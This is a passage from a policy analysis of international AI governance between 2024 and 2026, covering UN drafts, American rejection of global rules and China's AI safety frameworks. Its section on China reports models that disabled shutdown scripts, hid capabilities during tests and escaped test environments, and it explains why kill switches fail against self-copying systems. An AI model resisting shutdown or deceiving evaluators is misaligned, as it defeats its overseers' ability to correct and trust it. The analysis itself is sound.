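A resolution usually starts as a draft by one government, or by two diplomats whom the Assembly's president appoints to guide the talks. Other delegations object to phrases and propose new ones, and the drafters revise the text until no delegation wants to force a vote. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain guided the talks on resolution 79/325. The UN and others published successive drafts of that text and of the Compact, so readers can see what the negotiators removed.

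The first draft of the Compact, from April 2024, which appears in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, proposed a panel that would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning". Experts from governments' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would attend the dialogue and promote safety standards there. A fund for poorer countries would start with $100 million.

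The May draft, also published by Digital Watch, no longer contained the early warnings or the six-monthly reports. The June draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), no longer gave a sum for the fund but still had governments supporting common safety standards and risk management. In the final version, governments promised to share best practices instead. The sentence about new risks for humanity moved from the section on AI and other emerging technologies to the general introduction.

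The same thing happened in 2025. In February the two ambassadors published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed that the Panel assess the capabilities of AI as well as its risks, look ahead to future developments and "offer early warnings". The draft no longer included early warnings by March, and by June the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had also dropped the assessment of capabilities. These were serious losses for anyone worried about superintelligence, because that worry is about what future systems will be able to do. The Panel can still cover superintelligence under "risks", but it is not instructed to.

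Negotiators scaled back plans for a follow-up within two months. The 24 June draft called for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The 17 July draft replaced this with a negotiated declaration. Under the adopted text, the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact.

Some changes strengthened the texts. The June revision of the Compact added the promise of robust human oversight, a subject the first draft did not mention. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, which an earlier draft only encouraged.

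Some non-governmental groups also wanted a more limited role for the Panel and the Dialogue. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked that the Panel only collect and summarise existing knowledge, and welcomed the idea that the Dialogue's results would be non-binding. Seven civil-society organisations and three individual experts opposed negotiated outcomes from the Dialogue, arguing that these would duplicate work on AI regulation elsewhere in the UN. Their letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), gave predictive policing and emotion recognition as examples of high-risk AI. Campaigners for human rights and campaigners against extinction both wanted stronger texts, but competed over which dangers the texts should name.

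### Why consensus favours development

Any member state can ask for a vote, so a text passes by consensus only if every state is willing to accept it. Phrases about development and capacity are easy to agree on because developing countries, which are a majority in the Assembly, want them, and they cost richer countries little as long as no sums are attached. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not give up on capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's independence.

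The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also survives because each government can interpret it as describing what it already does, whether that means protecting privacy, preventing cyberattacks or censoring harmful content. "Extinction" and "superintelligence" are harder to interpret that way. If a technology could kill everyone, the companies building it should presumably stop, and the most obvious ones are American and Chinese. Some poorer countries would also suspect that the limits were meant to keep them behind.

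On the day the Assembly created the Panel, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same to the AI resolution, 79/325, but did not. A month later, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The administration had let the resolution pass despite this view, probably because it required so little.

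The need for consensus only partly explains why the texts do not mention superintelligence. The word is also missing from the earliest published drafts of the Compact and of resolution 79/325, as are "extinction" and "loss of control", so other delegations had no such wording to remove. Such language was also acceptable to the main powers. The United States and China had both endorsed wording on catastrophic harm and control at Bletchley Park, and a delegation could have proposed the same words in New York.

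### Military AI and nuclear weapons

All four civilian texts exclude military AI. The Assembly first took up military AI as a general subject in late 2024, in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, which excludes civilian AI.

The division between civilian and military AI does not fit the technology, though it is convenient for diplomats. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that civilian models could help people develop prohibited weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company can also sell the same frontier model to a hospital and an army. In November 2024, advisers to the US Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. If Congress had funded it and the armed forces had run it, the project would have been outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

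In resolution 79/239, on military AI, states explicitly acknowledged the need for safeguards that include "human judgment and control over the use of force". Another series of resolutions concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human input. In December 2025 the Assembly encouraged states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement on these weapons, with a view to future negotiations.

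The strongest wording is in the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals with the systems that governments use to command and control nuclear weapons. The Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight of these systems continue until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. It warns of "catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental launch, and recalls an older disarmament text about the survival of humankind. The civilian resolutions lack this language. However, resolution 80/23 is about the risk that officials will rely too much on a machine that malfunctions, invents facts or leaves them too little time to think, not the risk that an AI system will escape from its makers.

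| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (79/239) | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI, second resolution | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command and control (80/23) | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

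The United States changed its position between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the military AI text in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to United Nations records. The United States did not vote against or abstain on either that text or that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it voted against all three texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia, North Korea and Israel did too. China abstained on autonomous weapons in both years.

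France and Britain joined the opponents of the resolution on AI in nuclear command. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every state with nuclear weapons either voted against it or abstained. Yet the United States and China had affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the resolution cites their statement. The resolution goes further by calling for human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and it urges nuclear states to publish doctrines to that effect.

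### Did the UN texts carry the warning or dilute it?

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called resolution 79/325 a timely and substantive step when consensus was hard to find. On this view, the institutions matter more than the wording that founded them. The Panel's mandate does not prevent it from writing about loss of control, and it can form working groups and choose the themes of its briefs. Governments do not have to approve its report line by line, as they do the main summaries of the UN's climate panel. A warning from the Panel would reach all 193 states and, unlike a petition, would come from scientists the Assembly had appointed. The Assembly also put the subject of the nuclear resolution on its agenda for 2026.

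By contrast, critics cited in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* say the Compact became vaguer with each revision in order to secure agreement. A weak text can also do harm if it lets governments claim they have dealt with the problem. An official UN overview, UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, describes the Panel as an "early warning system" against threats that include AI in autonomous weapons. However, negotiators had deleted early warning from the Panel's mandate, which also excludes military AI.

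The Dialogue's opening meeting in September 2025 gave the critics more evidence. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) set out three challenges: the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, rules that are too slow, and AI's energy use. She did not mention loss of control.

The critics are right about early warning, which governments considered and dropped twice. Their case is weaker if they blame the UN process for removing a warning about superintelligence, because no published draft contained one. In the votes on nuclear command, the Assembly could adopt stronger wording only by majority rather than by consensus, and the states whose behaviour it was meant to change did not support it.

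The Compact put human oversight into official wording and made a political commitment to create a Panel and a Dialogue, and governments kept that commitment. Scientists' appeals about extinction probably did not bring this about. UNRIC traces both bodies to the Secretary-General's own advisory group on AI, and the Compact's first draft already included them in April 2024, before that group had finished its report. The Panel was free to write about loss of control, but whether it would do so became clear only with its first report and the Geneva session in the summer of 2026.

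## Washington's rejection of global AI governance, 2025 to mid-2026

The Trump administration let the General Assembly create its AI panel in August 2025, which had no power to impose requirements on anyone. But in Paris, New York and New Delhi, American officials bluntly opposed international rules on AI and eventually all global governance of it. Doubt about extreme danger was only one of several reasons they gave. In the same period, the administration arranged to examine frontier models for security risks, and the president proposed an international effort against biological weapons.

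### Paris, February 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, Vice President JD Vance told delegates on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said, when talking about jobs, that AI would never replace human beings, which someone who expected superintelligence would be unlikely to say.

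Vance's speech was less absolute than later American statements. He acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Vance also called for international regulatory regimes that fostered AI rather than strangling it.

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) quotes pledges on access to AI, sustainability, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and a promise to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy". None of these pledges concerns catastrophe or loss of control. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Dario Amodei,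 who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to deal with the risks of AI. A government could therefore have refused to sign because it took the danger more seriously than the signatories did, although nothing in Vance's speech suggests that this was the American motive.

### A renamed institute and a plan to win

After Bletchley, the Biden administration had set up a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fitted Vance's message, but the centre kept much of its work. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it was still convening an international network of safety institutes a year after the Paris summit.

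The administration set out its wider strategy in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race". The plan opens with the rivalry framing, declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it must win as it won the space race. But the introduction also commits the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the plan has sections on biosecurity and on research into controlling AI systems.

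The plan directed CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to work with frontier model developers to evaluate national security risks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these risks included new kinds of cyberattack and help with building weapons of mass destruction. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, welcomed the plan's sections on evaluation and control. It noted that the plan justified research into the inner workings of AI models by the models' use in defence, a narrower purpose than preventing a system from escaping human control.

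The plan criticised international bodies for Chinese influence, "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that promoted foreign cultural agendas. But Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* points out that it also advised American diplomats to use their position inside those bodies to argue for rules that favoured innovation. So in July 2025 the policy was to remain in these bodies and contest their direction. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found the plan's tone toward partner countries somewhat antagonistic, since it treated them mainly as potential customers or as obstacles.

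The government's summary of the plan, *AI Action Plan*, also mentions preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Free-riding here meant copying American technology, whereas for the scientists who called AI safety a global public good, it meant benefiting from other countries' precautions without taking any.

### Two speeches at the UN, September 2025

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI. This became the best-known American statement on the subject, but his reasons, recorded in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), received less attention. He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for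 "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that impeded progress. He accepted, however, that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states.

Yoshua Bengio had briefed the Council earlier in the same meeting. He said that AI might eventually operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and called this a problem "that threatens all of us". The Russian delegate then warned that a race for AI without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, endanger humanity's future, but he doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI as a general subject. Kratsios, by contrast, dismissed the danger and rejected global control of AI in any forum.

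President Trump had sounded different the day before. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that every country could trust, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining it. Trump proposed to address this lack of inspection by using AI mainly as a tool for checking on states. The proposal would not limit frontier AI, but it did call for international verification to address a danger to everyone, as the Venice scientists had for AI itself.

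The US government maintained its general position despite the proposal. That autumn, it told the Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive".

### The Safety Report and New Delhi, February 2026

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, came out on 3 February 2026. The United States had backed the first edition. This time, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* in the newsletter equitablefutures (2026), American officials commented on drafts but declined to support the final version. Their reason remained unclear. They may have objected to the contents, or the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international commitments that included leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

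The newsletter argued that the refusal protected nothing, because the report was not binding and China had backed it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* confirms that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A defender of the administration could correctly answer that campaigners cite agreed evidence when they later ask for rules. But that is a reason to dispute the evidence, and the administration published no rival assessment with its refusal.

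Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) again rejected global governance and accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He offered them American chips and models, finance to buy them and volunteers to help install them.

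The United States then signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did China and the rest of the G7. Brookings read this as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international institutions.

### Voluntary access and a partnership for growth, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or permits. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives a consultative role to the standards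 institute that houses CAISI.

Tanner and colleagues noted that the order does not say what officials should do with the 30 days, apart from identifying which models it covers. CAISI had its own agreements to evaluate models before release, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It was unclear whether the two arrangements would be connected.

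The order was weaker than Biden's, which had required developers to report their test results, and it fell far short of the legal compact that the London scientists had asked for in April. But its classified process for identifying frontier AI systems is hard to explain if the administration thought they were harmless.

A presidential memorandum three days later directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limited how the government used their products. A company that refused certain military uses on safety grounds could lose its federal business.

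At the end of June, the United States and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at a State Department summit on supply chains. The statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation", secure supplies of minerals and chips, and private investment. It mentions "secure and trusted" AI but does not mention extreme risk. When the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Washington sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

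| Text | Date | Main subject | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration | February 2025 | Inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy AI | Did not sign |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Evidence on capabilities and risks | Commented on drafts, declined to back it |
| Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Wide adoption and development | Signed |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | Growth, investment and supply chains | Signed, as host |

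The United States supported the two texts about spreading AI and stayed out of the two about risk or social aims. Subject matter explains this split better than a dislike of binding rules, which cannot explain it alone because none of the four texts created legal duties.

### Rejecting a global body and denying the danger

People who believed advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether an international body should help prevent one. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would fail, while Bengio wanted verified agreements. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's opposition to global rules with its scepticism about large-scale risks. Kratsios's speeches support that reading, but the federal testing agreements and the June order suggest instead that the government accepted that some dangers were real, mainly criminals or hostile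 states using AI as a weapon, and wanted to handle them itself.

Some members of Congress from both parties went further, raising concerns that did not depend on China getting ahead. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether losing control of AI in any country, including the United States, could endanger the whole world. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to test advanced models for risks including loss of control.

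### The administration's reasons, and the replies

Sovereignty came up in nearly every speech. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that governance must serve the interests of particular people and "so it must be local". This has a sound democratic basis, because voters can remove a president but not a UN official. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, took the Security Council speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American policy. But no UN body on civilian AI could dictate anything, and ratifying a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty. Bengio also told the Council that countries could lose their sovereignty to AI companies or to the models themselves. Purely local rules give a country no protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory in another country.

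The administration also feared that the wrong people would capture any regulator. Vance suspected that established companies might ask for safety rules to burden smaller competitors. The Action Plan warned of China, and Kratsios of bureaucrats. Vance's suspicion is reasonable in general, since large firms can afford lawyers and start-ups cannot. It fits frontier AI less well, because rules could be limited to the few companies able to train the largest models. Not every large company wanted more regulation, either. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was at the Paris summit, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. Staying away from an institution is also a poor way to limit China's influence over it, as the Action Plan recognised. Axios (2025) added that if an AI disaster happened, the United States might not belong to the agreements for dealing with it.

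Another objection was that regulation would hold back innovation. Kratsios feared that countries would abandon AI out of fear, as they had abandoned nuclear power, another source of abundance. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for preferring "permissionless innovation", in which developers may go ahead unless there is a good reason to stop them, to a precautionary approach. This principle is persuasive for most uses of AI, where mistakes can be corrected afterwards. If a tutoring program works badly, the school can stop using it, and a rule that delayed every such program would do more harm than good. But nobody could correct an irreversible loss of control. The nuclear comparison can also support precaution, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against reactors, and Kratsios himself named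 lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in America.

Doubt about China was probably the administration's best reason, though its officials seldom argued it in detail. In Paris, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that partnership with them "never pays off". He was warning other countries against buying Chinese technology, but the same distrust applies to a treaty. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after signing a ban that nobody could check. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the federal research centre Sandia National Laboratories, found that the American and Chinese governments disagreed about the proper role of the UN, so they might not agree on who should check compliance.

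Bengio told the Security Council that agreements must be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on verification methods in software and hardware. Since those methods were unfinished, the United States had good grounds in 2025 for refusing to sign a treaty limiting frontier AI, but weaker grounds for refusing to discuss one. Distrust is a reason to fund verification research, and Trump had offered to lead such an effort on biological weapons.

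The remaining reason was doubt that extreme risk is real. Kratsios called such risks "speculative", and some distinguished researchers agree with him, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio told the Council that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that governments should plan for loss-of-control scenarios "even if their probability is small". Kratsios's speeches contain no estimate of that probability and no argument that it is low enough to ignore, although much of the rest of his case depends on its being that low. Slower growth and some loss of national discretion are serious drawbacks if the danger is imaginary, but many governments would accept them to avoid even a one per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI.

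## China's appeal to a shared future for humanity

While American officials were rejecting global governance of AI, Chinese leaders were calling for it in the name of all humanity. They warned both that people might lose control of AI and that a few rich countries, above all the United States, might keep it from everyone else. The first warning uses the shared-threat framing. The second is closer to the rivalry framing because Chinese officials are blaming a rival state, though they also express it in the language of common humanity.

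### The phrase and its place in Chinese diplomacy

"Community with a shared future for mankind" is the official English version of a Chinese phrase that literally means a community of common destiny. President Hu Jintao used it in 2012, and from 2013 his successor, Xi Jinping, made it the leading idea of Chinese foreign policy. The Communist Party added it to its constitution in 2017, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018. Chinese diplomats apply it to trade, disease, climate and the internet. They mean that countries' fates are now so closely connected that they should seek security and prosperity together, while each keeps its own political system.

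The "shared future for humanity" that China describes belongs to a community of sovereign states, so China can appeal to it and still refuse outside supervision, much as Kratsios did when he insisted that governance must be local. The phrase's history also makes it hard for Americans to accept. In March 2018, the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution in the UN Human Rights Council that contained the phrase, and complained that China was trying to insert its leader's thinking into the language of human rights.

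Chinese statements on AI express the idea of a shared future for humanity more often than they use the phrase. In his main speech on AI, in July 2026, Xi referred to common security and "humanity's common values" but did not use the phrase.

### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called on developers to keep AI under human control at all times. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI, by which China means American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. MIRI quotes another passage in which China supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

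Other Chinese officials had already described loss of control more vividly. In July 2023 the ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior officials in China, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. Ding came closest to the argument Western campaigners make, because he blamed the race itself and not only China's rivals.

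At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that people should control AI however it developed, but two of his three proposals were about spreading the technology and inventing more of it. He also warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

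The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in the same week as the Trump administration's plan to win the AI race. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. In the translation by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, that point proposes timely risk assessments, testing systems, emergency response and sharing information about threats. A later point asks countries to recognise one another's safety-testing platforms, which could let a government without its own experts rely on tests done elsewhere. But Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that it did not specify which ministries would carry it out.

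Li's most concrete proposal was a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Little was known about its structure at first. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

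The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted 102 countries and international organisations at the conference that opened the next day, so most attendees did not sign. China is the only leading developer of frontier AI among the named founders. An organisation without the United States could help its members buy and use AI, but it could not set a joint limit on the most capable models.

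### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with thinking machines and made four proposals. In the second, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control. In the same paragraph he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to countries that put their own security above that of others. He later said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their measures against loss of control.

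Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin called this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She was one of five specialists who discussed the speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Xi had raised a similar alarm in January, but in a closed Politburo session and about future technologies in general.

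Most of the speech was about development. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings (including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or name any capability that laboratories should avoid building.

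### Four meanings of "controllable"

Chinese leaders had promised "controllable" AI for years before this speech, so a reader could easily conclude that they had always worried about runaway machines. The Chinese word, *kekong*, has at least four meanings in official use:

- **Political control.** The authorities decide what AI systems may tell the public. A chatbot that gave a forbidden account of Chinese history would be uncontrollable in this sense, even if it obeyed its user perfectly.
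- **Cybersecurity.** Outsiders cannot steal, corrupt or hijack a system. A self-driving car that crashes after a hacker interferes with it is out of control in this sense.
- **Domestic supply.** No foreign government can cut off the chips, software and tools that Chinese AI depends on.
- **Control over the AI system itself.** People can direct, correct or shut down the system, even if it is very capable and pursues aims of its own.

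The Carnegie Endowment found that when senior Chinese leaders used the stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context usually pointed to national security and sovereign control rather than the technical safety of AI systems. Translation adds confusion because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

Xi's use of *shikong*, "loss of control", is better evidence of concern about the AI systems themselves. He linked it to how fast AI was advancing, which has no obvious connection with censorship or chip supplies. But Arcesati doubted that he meant exactly what Western researchers mean. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. The meanings also overlap in a one-party state, because a system that escaped human control would also have escaped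 the Party's control.

### Loss of control in three editions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document, is the clearest record of how official thinking has changed. A cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 has published an edition each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures, but no edition is binding.

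| Edition | Where loss of control appears | What the committee described |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Last item under "ethical risks" | AI that might in future gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A new governance principle, and a new category of wider effects on society | Much the same behaviour, after a possible sudden leap in intelligence |
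| 3.0, September 2026 | Preface, governance principle, technical flaws of models, and wider effects | Models already reported to have deceived testers, resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers the risk of AI escaping human control in a single sentence, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, education and having children. The sentence also mixes consciousness with behaviour, although a system would not need to be self-aware to copy itself or resist being switched off.

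The committee wrote in the second edition that such an outcome "cannot be excluded" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The more important change was in the remedies. A new appendix required that humans keep the final say at critical stages, and the committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). These measures assume that the system will let people use them, so they fail if it can copy itself elsewhere or disable them, which is the case they are meant for.

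TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses this weakness. The committee cited industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and of models that noticed a test and hid what they could do. It concluded that this behaviour raised new problems for interrupting AI systems and for trusting safety test results. The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 had already made the same point about deception.

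The committee went further in the preface, which MIRI quotes in the official English. It described a "self-accelerating trend" of AI that improves itself, and wrote that whether this might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". The principles also list risks to human survival among those that require timely action, and include a commitment to study common guidelines on catastrophic risk.

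The third edition's principle on preventing loss of control repeats a sentence from Xi's July speech almost word for word, so it shows officials following Xi rather than reaching a separate judgment. Officials probably influenced Xi as well. The second edition included a principle on loss of control ten months before he used the term, and his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks matches categories the committee already used.

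The third edition still calls innovation the first priority, as the first edition did. It also still lists foreign export restrictions as a safety risk of AI, which puts American policy on the same list of risks as deceptive models. The first edition nevertheless told Chinese developers to comply with export controls when they supplied models abroad.

### Do Chinese leaders mean it?

Those who see real and growing concern about extreme risk can cite evidence beyond the frameworks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks, but that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. In February 2026 the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added deception and loss of control to its tests of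 AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Sheehan and Singer judged that the second framework was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The committee released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The third edition also came out during the cybersecurity week. The warning is more credible because addressing it to China's own bureaucracy does little to win support abroad.

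Some evidence points the other way, even within this technical community. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely to happen soon.

On another reading, China wants to lead developing countries and sell to them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, described WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Schaefer thought the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts because these countries cannot afford the best American models and resent rules they did not help to write. WAICO's membership and the gifts in Xi's speech fit this account well, as does the timing of Kimi K3, a powerful model that the Chinese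 company Moonshot AI announced during the conference.

This reading does not explain why Xi mentioned loss of control at all. Training places and cheap models would have pleased most of his audience on their own, because developing countries' governments had shown at the UN that they cared more about access than about catastrophe.

Lu's explanation combines the two. While Chinese models lagged, officials thought the dangers of the most advanced systems were for other countries to deal with. As the models approached the frontier, China faced those dangers itself, and foreign customers and governments had more reason to ask whether Chinese AI was safe. A government in that position would gain from taking safety seriously and from being seen to do so. This is the most plausible of the three accounts because it explains both the technical detail in the frameworks and the sales pitch in Shanghai.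 If it is right, China will give safety less weight whenever it conflicts with market share.

### Open models as a test

They conflict most clearly over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies have won users worldwide with these models, and Xi's speech encouraged open source. China promised at the same conference to provide high-performance open models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

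Open models are the most generous part of China's appeal in terms of access. A hospital in a poor country can run one on its own computers without paying an American company or asking its permission. But a developer cannot recall a model after release, and one-click control does not work on a file that thousands of people have already saved. TC260 acknowledged in the third framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no one can apply a repair to every copy. In the second edition, the committee had responded to the danger only by asking for better assessment of flaws that pass from one model to another.

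Schaefer expected Beijing to keep supporting open models for now, but with more testing before release. Arcesati noted press reports that China might limit foreign access to its open models, but could not tell whether officials feared unsafe systems or the loss of valuable technology. A rule that stopped both Chinese and foreign users from downloading a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence that officials were worried about safety.

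China's binding rules on AI are extensive, but they mostly address matters other than superintelligence. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Chinese officials can therefore hold back a product before release, while the American government had no officials with that power in mid-2026. Sheehan and Singer found that the main reason for the binding rules so far had been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Lu described the requirements on the underlying models as modest. Officials have mainly checked the content that products generate, not whether the products would resist being shut down.

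### What China has committed itself to

The table uses the four levels of traction, from attention to binding rules. It shows only what the Chinese government or Chinese companies undertook, not whether foreign appeals were the cause.

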